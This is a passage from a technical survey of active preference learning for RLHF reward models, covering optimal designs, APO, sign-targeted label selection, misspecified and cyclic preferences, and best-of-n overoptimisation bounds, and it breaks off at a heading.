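Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, trace this approach to Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), who proved that the two criteria lead to the same design. Under that design, the largest variance in the pool is exactly $d/n$.

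The proof takes two steps. The average of $z^\top M^{-1}z$ over the pairs in the design is the trace of $M^{-1}M$, which is $d$, so no design can bring the largest value below $d$. Moving a little weight onto a pair $z$ changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate $z^\top M^{-1}z - d$. If some pair had a value above $d$, moving weight onto it would increase the determinant, so under a D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant, no pair has a value above $d$.

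A preference label carries less information than such a measurement. The relevant matrix is the Fisher information, $\sum p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $p$ is the probability that an expert prefers the first response. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most one quarter, the largest variance is at least $4d/n$ for any design. The table gives the corresponding lower bound on the standard deviation for the worst-predicted pair.

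| Features $d$ | 2,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | fewer labels than features | 0.91 |
| 154 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

A reward difference of 0.91 corresponds to a 71% preference. If all 4,096 features are in use, even the best choice of 20,000 pairs leaves some moderately clear preferences undetermined.

### Where random sampling falls short

If pairs are chosen for labeling at random, $M$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the pool, and the average of $z^\top M^{-1}z$ over the pool is again $d$. Random sampling therefore has an average variance of $d/n$, which is also the variance of the worst pair under the best design.

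Suppose 99% of pairs differ only in clarity, 1% differ only in whether the recommended dose is safe, and the network has one feature for clarity and one for dose safety. The table shows three ways to allocate 1,000 labels, again with noise of variance 1.

| Choice of labels | Clarity / dose labels | Variance, clarity | Variance, dose | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 990 / 10 | 0.0010 | 0.100 | 0.0020 |
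| D- and G-optimal | 500 / 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Lowest average | 909 / 91 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.0012 |

A random sample would need 50,000 labels to include 500 on dose pairs, so the savings factor for these rare pairs is 50. The same design saves nothing for the average pair, and even the design that is best for the average pair saves a factor of only 1.7. Whether selection is worthwhile therefore depends on whether a developer cares about typical responses or unusual ones, and oversight is often concerned with the unusual ones.

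This also qualifies the earlier result about a rare fault. Experts could find that fault only by checking hundreds of responses, because nothing marked it in advance. Here the network has a feature for dose safety, so the rare pairs stand out before anyone labels them. Without such a feature, the design can't distinguish them from the others.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, proved a theorem about the same weakness. Their construction has two features and $N$ prompts, each with a good response and a bad one. The feature difference between the two responses is $(1, 0)$ on all prompts but the last, where it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which points partly the opposite way. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the good response is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

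With 10,000 prompts and 100 random labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample misses the odd prompt and experts are unanimous on the others. The best fit of length $\alpha$ is then $(\alpha, 0)$, which ranks the responses to the odd prompt in the wrong order. Two labels, one for each kind of prompt, would almost always have given exactly the true weights.

Das and colleagues conclude that uniform sampling leaves a constant gap between the learned policy and the best one. This conclusion depends on measuring the gap by the reward lost on the worst prompt. In this example the policy loses about 9.2 on one prompt in 10,000, so its average loss over all prompts is less than 0.001.

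### Active Preference Optimization and one-pass reward modelling

The algorithm that Das and colleagues propose, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses the prompt and the two responses for which $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$ is largest, where $H$ is the Fisher information of the labels so far plus a small multiple of the identity. After $T$ labels, the reward lost on the worst prompt is at most about

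$$d\sqrt{\kappa/T}.$$

The number $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ that the model allows. It is 22 if rewards differ by at most 3, and about 22,000 if they can differ by as much as 10.

This guarantee is of little use at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features, 6,400 labels, $\kappa = 22$ and constants set to 1, the bound on the lost reward is 240, but no two rewards differ by more than 3. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 37 billion labels.

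Li, Qian and colleagues prove the same bound for a faster algorithm in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*. APO refits the weights to all past labels after every new one, so its running time grows faster than $T^2$. Their method replaces the loss on each new label with a quadratic approximation, takes one step to update the weights and discards the label. Its running time is proportional to $T$, and its storage doesn't grow with $T$.

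They also give a bound for a fixed dataset, which depends on how well the labelled pairs cover the responses that the best policy would give. If the dataset covers those responses as well as it covers an average pair, this bound is also about $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$. The guarantee for active selection is better only when a random dataset covers those responses poorly.

They used four methods to train a reward model on 6,400 labels from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 64,000 prompts. The table gives the average accuracy on test pairs over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.3 to 0.6 points.

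| Fitting method | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on all labels | 69.51% | 69.82% |
| One pass | 68.97% | 70.43% |

With ordinary refitting, selection added 0.3 points, which is within the spread. With one-pass fitting, it added about 1.5. Li, Qian and colleagues write that their active method matches passive learning with 21% of the labels, which would be a savings factor of almost 5. But a random sample of the same size, 6,400 labels, came within a point of the active method's accuracy. When accuracy barely rises with more labels, a small difference in accuracy produces a large savings factor. The gain in computing time is clearer, since training took 1,489 seconds, compared with 4,982 for APO's method.

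Das and colleagues report a much larger saving on an easier task. They trained a GPT-2 reward model to prefer positive film reviews, using 5,000 preference pairs. With 5% of the pairs, APO's reward model was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%, a savings factor of more than 8. The labels contained no noise because they came from a sentiment classifier, which always picked the response it scored as more positive. The features of a language model trained on film reviews probably also capture sentiment well.

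Their second experiment used Gemma-2b and dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They built the training set so that 56% of its pairs had a reward difference below 1, compared with 43% in the source data. They say random sampling is more likely to do badly on such a set. Policies trained with APO's reward model beat those trained with the random-sampling reward model in 60% of comparisons, but part of that margin may come from how the training set was built.

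### Active Reward Modeling

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, first circulated as *Reviving The Classics*, apply the D-optimal criterion to the Fisher information. They estimate $p$ with the current reward model and look for the batch of pairs that maximises

$$\Big|\sum_{i} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top\Big|.$$

A second version, which they call past-aware, adds the information from earlier labels to the sum.

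The criterion favors pairs with large feature differences but gives little weight to those with a predictable result. If pairs differ along a single direction and differences of every size are available, a pair with a reward difference of $u$ carries information in proportion to $u^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an expert prefers the better response. This quantity is about 0.01 at a difference of 0.2, peaks at 0.44 at a difference of 2.4, where $p$ is 0.92, and falls to 0.09 at a difference of 6. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with a predictable result to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. A near-tie can still be informative if the two responses differ strongly in features whose effects on the reward cancel out.

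Finding the best batch is a combinatorial problem, so the method approximates it by giving every pair in the pool a weight of 1, computing how fast the determinant changes with each weight, and taking the pairs with the largest rates. The rates depend on the whole pool but not on which other pairs are chosen, so two near-duplicates can both end up in the batch.

They tested eight selection rules with embeddings from three models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B) on Anthropic's harmless and helpful datasets. They kept the embeddings fixed and trained a small reward network on top with three hidden layers of 64 units, so the design used 64 features instead of several thousand. In each round they drew 500 prompts and 20,000 candidate pairs, selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling, and retrained the network. Published reward models supplied the labels.

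The two D-optimal versions ranked the test responses more accurately than the other rules and varied less between runs. They did better with smaller batches, which kept the features and the estimates of $p$ more up to date. Shen and colleagues present these gains as learning curves and don't report the factor by which the D-optimal versions reduce the number of labels needed.

They also let the selection rules pair responses to *different* prompts, which improved the efficiency of every rule in most cases. The rule that picks the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% gained the most. Such comparisons only make sense if a single reward scale applies to all prompts. An expert can easily say which of two treatment plans for the same patient is better, but may find it much harder to compare a treatment plan with a proof.

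Zhao and Jun find a weakness in D- and G-optimal designs, which narrow each confidence interval regardless of where it lies. If a reward difference is certainly positive, its exact size doesn't affect which response the model ranks higher. Suppose there are 100 independent features, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Spreading labels evenly takes on the order of $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels to get every sign right, while concentrating on the hard feature takes about 200. In their test with a frozen Gemma 2 model, D-optimal selection did well early on but then improved more slowly. They attribute the slowdown to the method not using the labels it collects. Their own selection rules, designed for comparisons, also depend on how far each estimated reward difference is from zero.

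### When the reward is not linear in the features

The guarantees of Das and colleagues, Li, Qian and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun assume that the reward, or the feature-based score it determines, is exactly linear. If it isn't, an error remains that more labels cannot remove. Suppose the true reward difference of every pair lies within $\zeta$ of some linear function. With unlimited labels from a G-optimal design, a known result for misspecified linear models bounds the remaining error on any pair by

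$$(1+\sqrt d)\,\zeta.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ arises because small errors add up, and the error can actually grow this much. Suppose the design consists of $d$ pairs, one per feature, each differing only in that feature and by 1, and the true reward difference of each is $\zeta$ higher than the linear function gives. For a pair that differs in every feature by $1/\sqrt d$, the prediction is then too high by $d\cdot\zeta/\sqrt d = \sqrt d\,\zeta$. That pair's own deviation from the linear function can add another $\zeta$. With $\zeta = 0.1$, the total error is 0.9 for 64 features and 6.5 for 4,096. An error of 6.5 is enough to reverse a preference that nearly all experts share.

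Random sampling has no such factor on average. With unlimited random labels, least squares minimises the average squared error over the pool, so that error is at most $\zeta^2$. Selecting which examples to label can therefore produce a worse reward model than random sampling.

Suppose the only feature measures how much more detail the first response contains. In 99% of pairs the feature equals 1, and experts value the extra detail, so the reward difference is $+1$. In the other 1% the feature equals 3, but the extra detail is padding, and the reward difference is $-1$. The head has a single weight, so its predicted reward difference has the same sign for both kinds of pair.

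When the labeled pairs are chosen at random, the weight is about 0.90 and the reward model ranks 99% of pairs correctly. A D-optimal design picks the pairs with the largest feature difference, because they would be the most informative if the reward were linear. It therefore labels only the padded responses. The weight then converges to $-1/3$, the reward model ranks 99% of pairs incorrectly, and further labels only make it more confident.

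The noise-tolerant algorithms of classical active learning avoid this failure because they count misfit as part of the noise floor and still approach the best linear rule. Optimal designs don't guarantee this, so a developer who uses one can have experts label a random sample as well. In this example, 20 random pairs would be enough to expose the problem. She can also give every pair some chance of selection and weight each label by the inverse of that chance. This restores the fit that random sampling would give but makes the estimate noisier.

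The random sample also helps separate misfit from disagreement among experts. Suppose a linear head levels off at 30% error on random pairs, while two experts agree on 80% of them. Label noise then accounts for at most 20 points, so at least 10 come from misfit. Reducing those 10 points would require better features rather than more labels from the same experts.

Some misfit is unrelated to the features, because experts may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can reproduce such a cycle. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong et al.) describes cyclic preferences with a low-rank matrix over the same $d$ features. At the lowest possible rank, this matrix has 8,189 free parameters for 4,096 features, compared with about 8.4 million for an unrestricted one. In the simplest case, allowing for cycles therefore roughly doubles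 the number of unknowns, which is manageable if the labels were nearly sufficient before.

### Training the backbone and reading fine distinctions

Developers often train the head together with the backbone, the pretrained network below it. This can reduce the misfit, but the reward model is then no longer a linear rule with 4,096 unknowns, so the bounds for the head don't apply. As with the kernel features, the selection rule would also measure uncertainty using features that training then changes.

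Zhao and Jun freeze the backbone for this reason. They say that updating it often distorts the features in unstable ways, citing a 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. Shen and colleagues keep the embeddings fixed and retrain a small network after every batch. A developer could also use the frozen features only to select examples, then train the whole network on the chosen labels. The labels would still be valid, but no theorem discussed here shows how many labels this would save.

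Experiments on reward models give only indirect evidence that a linear head can detect safety-relevant distinctions. Shen and colleagues conjecture that their method works because the embeddings are already close to linear features. Their results on the harmless dataset show that the embeddings contain information about harmfulness, but their model had three nonlinear layers between the embeddings and the head. Zhao and Jun used a linear head on frozen features, with data that mix helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared selection rules with one another, so their experiment doesn't show how much a fully trained network would gain. In both studies, the harmful responses come from ordinary dialogue, where harm is often visible in the wording.

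Expert review has to catch subtler differences. Suppose two proofs are identical except for a sign error, and their feature vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. The squared length of $z$ is then 0.02, compared with 2 for two unrelated responses. To give the correct proof a reward advantage of 3, the head needs a weight vector of length 21 or more.

The selection rule also picks such pairs late. Suppose it scores pairs by $z^\top V^{-1}z$, where $V$ is the identity plus the sum of $zz^\top$ over the labelled pairs. If no label has yet covered the direction of the sign error, the pair of proofs scores 0.02. A pair of unrelated responses in another direction starts at 2 and falls below 0.02 only after 50 labels in that direction. Experts would therefore label about 200,000 pairs before seeing the two proofs if there were 4,096 such directions, or about 7,700 if there were 154.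 Scaling every $z$ to the same length would get the proofs labelled earlier, but it would do the same for two responses that differ only in a comma.

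## Preference comparisons as labels

Optimal designs treat a preference label as a measurement of a reward difference, but the measurement is crude. The expert only picks one of two responses, so her label carries at most one bit. The label's noise depends on the size of the reward difference, which the developer is trying to estimate. Comparisons within a prompt also cannot determine the overall level of the reward for that prompt, no matter how many the expert makes.

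### What one comparison can tell

Ten responses to a prompt have about 3.6 million possible rankings. An error-free comparison can at best halve the number of rankings still possible, so an expert needs at least 22 comparisons to find the right one. If each answer had a 27% chance of being wrong, it would carry about 0.16 bits of information, and she would need at least 138 comparisons.

Not knowing the overall level of the reward for a prompt does no harm in policy training. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model as

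$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. But the constant matters if a developer wants to send experts every response that scores below some threshold. The labels say nothing about whether a score of 2 on one prompt is worse than a score of 5 on another, and the network fills in the difference from whatever its features happen to suggest. An expert who compares two invalid proofs can only say which is less bad.

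### Near-ties are informative and expensive

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label carries Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the reward gap, where $p$ is the probability that an expert prefers the better response. This is highest at a tie, which suggests sending experts the closest pairs when the goal is to estimate the gap. If the developer only wants to know which of two responses is better and asks $n$ independent experts, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. The table gives the number of votes needed to bring this bound down to 5%, and the smaller number calculated from the binomial distribution.

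| Experts' split | Reward gap | Fisher information per label | Bits about which is better | Votes (Hoeffding) | Votes (binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | no number suffices | no number suffices |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 600 | about 270 |
| 80/20 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 17 | 7 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 10 | 3 |

The two measures disagree because Fisher information describes how precisely a label measures the gap, while the difficulty of settling the gap's direction also depends on its size. At 55/45 each label is about 1.5 times as informative as at 80/20, but the gap is about a seventh as large, so settling its direction takes about 48 times as much information.

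A near-tie is worth labelling if the responses differ in several features whose effects cancel out, because the label also gives information about other pairs. If they differ in just one feature that no other pair shares, hundreds of votes would only show which of two nearly equal responses is better.

### Small gaps and hidden gaps

Experts can split evenly between two responses even when one is better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models each label as depending on $a\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap the expert would see after full deliberation and $a$ is an attention multiplier. The model can also include a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. An error buried in a long proof can produce a large $\Delta$ but a small $a$.

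Suppose the true gap is 2. With $a = 1$, experts split 88 to 12, and three votes find the better response with 96% probability. With $a = 0.1$, they split 55 to 45 and need about 270 votes for similar accuracy. Xing also proves a lower bound for any test with an error probability of at most 5%, which is about 81 votes when $a = 0.1$.

The information in a label is $a^2p(1-p)$, where $a$ is the attention multiplier, so near a tie, doubling $a$ roughly quadruples the information in each label. If $a$ is zero, labels carry no information, however many are collected. Xing concludes that choosing queries cannot make up for a lack of attention unless the choice also raises attention. This seriously limits expert oversight, since the pairs that most need an expert tend to be those where the flaw is hard to see.

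Response times may help tell the two cases apart. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Judging bars is far simpler than checking a proof, and people may take a long time when two options are truly tied, so the result is mainly a reason for labelling platforms to release response times.

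### Getting every sign right

Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair in a fixed pool correctly with high probability. A pair's sign is settled once the uncertainty about its reward gap is smaller than the gap itself, so they divide the one by the other. With $\lambda_z$ the share of labels that goes to pair $z$ and $H(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z p_z(1-p_z)zz^\top$, the ideal design solves

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(w^\top z)^2}.$$

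Suppose the pool contains three kinds of pair. The two items in a pair differ in only one feature, and that feature is different for each kind. The table compares this design with one that makes all three uncertainties equal, which is the aim of Das and colleagues' APO.

| Reward gap | Label share, equal uncertainty | Label share, uncertainty divided by gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 2% |
| 1 | 27% | 5% |
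| 0.2 | 22% | 93% |
| **Labels for 95% confidence in each sign** | **about 1,260** | **about 290** |

The savings factor is 4.3.

Zhao and Jun's algorithm begins with a warm-up that spreads labels by a G-optimal design, since the gaps are still unknown. In each later round, it estimates the gaps, drops the pairs whose estimated gaps are safely far from zero, and halves the threshold for the next round. At the end, experts label all the pairs chosen in these rounds again, because the confidence bound holds only for labels whose selection did not depend on earlier answers.

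The number of labels is at most about $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors, plus the warm-up and a few other terms. Zhao and Jun call this the first guarantee for active preference learning that adapts to the difficulty of each problem. Their lower bound shows that the $\rho^*$ term is close to necessary. If no true gap exceeds $B$, the $\rho^*$ term and the lower bound differ by a factor of at most $1/(8\kappa_B)$, ignoring logarithms, where $\kappa_B$ is the Fisher information at a gap of $B$. This maximum is 2.8 for $B = 3$ and about 50 for $B = 6$. In the three-feature example, a strategy that is 95% reliable on all such problems needs at least 193 labels on average.

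The warm-up is much further from practice. Its length grows with the square of the number of features, and the constant is large. Zhao and Jun's synthetic test has 100 pairs and 15 features. At 95% confidence, their formula requires more than six million warm-up labels for this test, but they used 75. For 4,096 features, 20,000 pairs and gaps of up to 3, the formula gives about three trillion labels.

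Besides a linear reward, the theorem assumes that no pair in the pool is an exact tie. This holds for almost any real pool but doesn't help much, because the smallest gap can still be tiny. If a million pairs have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 3, the smallest is about 0.000003, and determining which response in that pair has the higher reward takes over a trillion labels unless the two have nearly identical features. Getting that pair wrong would make no practical difference, and a developer who ignores gaps below 0.2 needs at most about 270 labels for each independent distinction.

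Most of the experiments use a simpler greedy rule, which picks the pair that maximizes confidence width minus estimated gap. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, it ranked held-out pairs more accurately than five other rules. Each pair in that dataset has one fixed label, so the test can't show whether repeated votes on near-ties help.

Zhao and Jun also had the reward models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two published reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives, but only slightly better than D-optimal selection, and some confidence intervals included zero. They used only synthetic data to test the algorithm with the guarantee, in a practical version that departs from the theorem. It also did best there, but they measured the share of pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty, not the share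 ranked correctly.

### Finding the best response to each prompt

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove a bound of order $d^2/\Delta^2$ on the number of label requests for $d$ features. Their $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero gap between the best response to a prompt and any other response to that prompt. Zhao and Jun define $\Delta$ as the smallest gap within any pair in the pool.

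For a prompt with four responses whose rewards are 3, 2, 1.05 and 1, Ji and colleagues' $\Delta$ is 1, the gap between the best response and the runner-up. If the pool contains all six pairs, Zhao and Jun's $\Delta$ is 0.05, the gap between the two worst responses. The value of $1/\Delta^2$ is therefore 400 times larger under Zhao and Jun's definition.

Ji and colleagues' algorithm draws one response to each prompt at random and pairs it with the one that could plausibly be better by the widest margin. It requests a label only if the uncertainty about their difference exceeds a threshold proportional to $\Delta$. The number of requests stays bounded however many prompts arrive, but with constants and logarithms set to 1 and $\Delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 410,000 labels for 64 features and 1.7 billion for 4,096. The developer must also know $\Delta$ in advance or try several values.

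The version for language models, called ADPO, requests a label when the model's predicted reward gap between two responses is below 1.5, meaning the model gives its favoured response less than an 82% chance of being preferred. For other pairs, it trains on the model's own prediction. Ji and colleagues compared ADPO with ordinary direct preference optimisation on a 7-billion-parameter model, using the average score on six public benchmarks.

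| Training method | Expert labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| All pairs labelled | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Same run, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own predictions | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

Ji and colleagues present this result as matching the usual method with half the labels. But the ordinary run had already nearly reached its final score with 35,700 labels, so the task left little room to save labels. Selecting labels without also training on the model's own predictions did slightly worse than no selection, which suggests that the gain came from training on those predictions. Most of the gain also came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, while the scores on three others fell. Ji and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover ADPO.

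### Why the target decides how many labels are enough

The same four responses show how much the possible targets can differ. The table gives the true expected reward of the policy that results from each of four sets of estimates, assuming that the starting model is equally likely to give each response and that $\beta = 1$.

| Estimated rewards | Pairs ranked correctly | Best response found | Expected reward |
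|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1.05, 1 (exact) | 6 of 6 | yes | 2.44 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1.05 | 5 of 6 | yes | 2.44 |
| 2.2, 2, 1.05, 1 | 6 of 6 | yes | 2.16 |
| 2.9, 3, 1.05, 1 | 5 of 6 | no | 2.29 |

Swapping the two worst responses barely harms the policy, although telling them apart takes thousands of votes. Underestimating the gap between the two best does more harm, even though every ranking stays correct. The estimates that put the wrong response on top still produce a better policy than this underestimate does. With a much smaller $\beta$, the policy would nearly always give the top-scoring response, and the relevant goal would be to find the best response.

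A lower bound for one target therefore doesn't limit another. The trillion labels for the closest pair in a pool are necessary only if every pair must be ranked correctly. Correct signs also don't guarantee a good policy, because the policy depends on the sizes of the gaps. Zhao and Jun leave open how the quality of the reward model affects the language model trained against it.

Expert review has a narrower aim than any of these targets. The reward model must score harmful responses well below acceptable ones, so that training makes the harmful ones rare, but the order among acceptable responses hardly matters. Most near-ties therefore fall outside this aim, except pairs that look tied only because the expert was in a hurry and missed a fault.

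### Annotators who want different things

All these guarantees assume that one reward function generates the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that when annotators have different values, each may follow the Bradley-Terry model while the group does not. They also show that nobody can learn the average reward of a mixed group from anonymous comparisons. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance that a response beats an alternative drawn from the dataset.

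The result therefore depends on which pairs were sampled. In their example, half the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, the fit also ranks the second response highest. If the third response makes up 4%, the fit ranks the first response highest, even with unlimited data.

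Active learning deliberately changes these shares, so selected labels and random labels can lead to different rankings no matter how many labels the experts provide. When they do, a savings factor is meaningless because the two learners don't converge to the same ranking. Weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability, the remedy for misfit in linear heads, would restore the random-sampling ranking, but that ranking is still not the one given by average reward.

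Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an anonymous 50/50 split is ambiguous. Every annotator may be guessing, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may see a tie that the form doesn't let them report. These cases need to be handled differently, but collecting more anonymous votes cannot distinguish them.

Two changes to the labelling form can help distinguish lasting disagreement between annotators from ties. The first is to show the same annotator a pair twice. Lasting disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator disagrees with herself. If those rates are 50% and 10%, lasting disagreement is 0.8, so most of the split reflects differing views. The second is to let annotators decline to choose, which reveals ties that a forced choice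 hides.

Doing this for every pair takes many labels. For a single pair, with a margin of 0.1 around the decision thresholds and 95% confidence, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 1,000 labels with the option to decline. Their simulations needed only 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other kind. A developer could use far fewer labels by measuring the average over a whole category of pairs, where 400 repeats and 400 second opinions would give the average lasting disagreement to within about 0.14.

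Other kinds of extra information also help identify preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices and response times together identify the average preference of an anonymous group, assuming that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold that is the same for everyone. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses.

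### Cycles

A group of experts can have cyclic preferences, which no reward function can reproduce, even when each expert is consistent. If three experts rank responses as ABC, BCA and CAB, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when experts' rankings are random, with all orders equally likely, the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows, though real experts agree far more than random rankings would.

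Xing measured how much cycles matter in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and rarely compared pairs of models, leaving 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average ($p = 0.008$). Giving each model a single score therefore cannot fully explain these votes, but the best such scores lose only about 0.003 bits per comparison. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to $p = 0.06$. The votes also pool many prompts and many people, so they provide little evidence about cycles within one expert's judgement.

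The misfit was small on average, but it can still reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Experts prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time, because C's fault is obvious only next to B. The majority is right on every pair, yet Xing shows that a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs ranks B above A. In the small-gap approximation he uses, the fit recovers the right order if the A–B pair gets more than twice as many labels as each of the others. A sampling rule that favours near-ties could therefore correct the ranking here, but uneven sampling could cause a ranking error in another problem.

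Labels from language models may be even less consistent. If a labeler prefers A to B and B to C, the Bradley-Terry model requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as either of the other two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this requirement on language models' choices and rejected it for nearly all the datasets it examined.

### The wrong curve

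The link function turns a reward gap into a choice probability, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes it is logistic. The exact curve hardly matters for a single pair, because the majority favours the better response under any increasing curve that passes through 50% at a gap of zero, but it does matter when the reward model combines labels from different pairs. Zhao and Jun allow other curves, but the learner has to know which one applies. Ji and colleagues need a known lower bound on the curve's slope.

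In Shirali and colleagues' example, halving every reward gap inside the logistic function makes annotators noisier without changing anyone's rewards. When all three responses are sampled equally often, this added noise reverses the fitted order of the first two. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four responses for which the log-odds favour one group, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives that group the lower average reward.

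*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the more drastic claim that, when $n$ responses are compared in random pairs, any departure $\gamma$ from the Bradley-Terry probabilities raises the number of labels needed from about $n\log n/\Delta^2$ to about $n^2/\gamma^2$. For 500 responses and $\gamma = 0.08$, which the paper derives from typical annotator agreement, that is 39 million labels. But under this formula, smaller departures require more labels. The formula seems to give the number of labels needed to measure every pair separately to an accuracy of $\gamma$, which a developer who can accept a slightly wrong reward doesn't need to do. The paper cautions that its result doesn't make RLHF useless.

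*Sign-SZPO* (2025) learns without a link function. It updates the policy directly from the direction of preferences and never fits a reward model. This avoids the risk of choosing the wrong link function, but it also leaves the developer without a reward model that could be used to decide which pairs an expert should see.

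## Policies that change while the reward model is trained

Classical bounds control a reward model's error only on the distribution of responses from the policy that existed when the experts gave their labels. A reward model that ranks 99% of those response pairs the way an expert would may be less accurate later, because training moves the policy toward high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates. To keep the reward model accurate, a developer needs either more labels than the classical count or labels on different responses.

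### Picking the best of n samples

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. For each prompt, the developer draws $n$ responses, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. A response must be drawn to be returned, and the chance of drawing it at least once in $n$ tries is at most $n$ times its probability in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore raises the probability of any response, or set of responses, by at most a factor of $n$.

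If the reward model badly overrates 1% of the policy's responses, best-of-n returns one of them at most $n$% of the time. In the worst case, the reward model scores these responses above all others, so best-of-n returns one whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

| Samples $n$ | Upper bound on overrated responses | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
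| 4 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 16% | 15% |
| 64 | 64% | 47% |
| 256 | no limit | 92% |

At $n = 64$ the guarantee rules out almost nothing. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves a similar result for comparisons. The error $\varepsilon$ is how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two random responses from the original policy is better. If best-of-n supplies one of the two responses, this error grows by at most a factor of $n$. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $n = 64$, the bound is 64%, which is worse than the 50% error of random guessing.

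They also bound how far the win rate of best-of-n can fall short of a better policy's. The first term in the bound accounts for good responses that $n$ draws miss, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The second term is $n\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and constants set to 1, it exceeds 1 once $n$ reaches 22, so the bound no longer rules anything out. A nearly matching lower bound applies to every method that uses only samples and their scores. So in the worst case the developer needs a more accurate reward model, which requires labels.

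Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that returns a random response from the top $1/M$ of the sample. This keeps the factor at about $M$, however many responses the developer draws. In the worst case, with $M = 8$ and 1,000 draws, about 8% of returned responses are overrated, whereas ordinary best-of-1,000 would return an overrated one almost every time. But the variant makes less use of the reward model when its scores are right.

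The factor $n$ also changes how many labels a developer needs. For at most 1% of responses to be overrated after best-of-64, the reward model may overrate at most 0.016% of the original ones. With noise-free labels, passive learning needs about 64 times as many labels to reach that error, while binary search for a cut-off needs six more. Choosing which responses to label therefore saves more when the policy will be optimised hard, provided the problem allows an exponential speedup. With noisy labels, the leading terms for passive and active learning both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so both counts rise about 4,000-fold and active learning still saves a factor of about $1/\nu$.

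### Coverage

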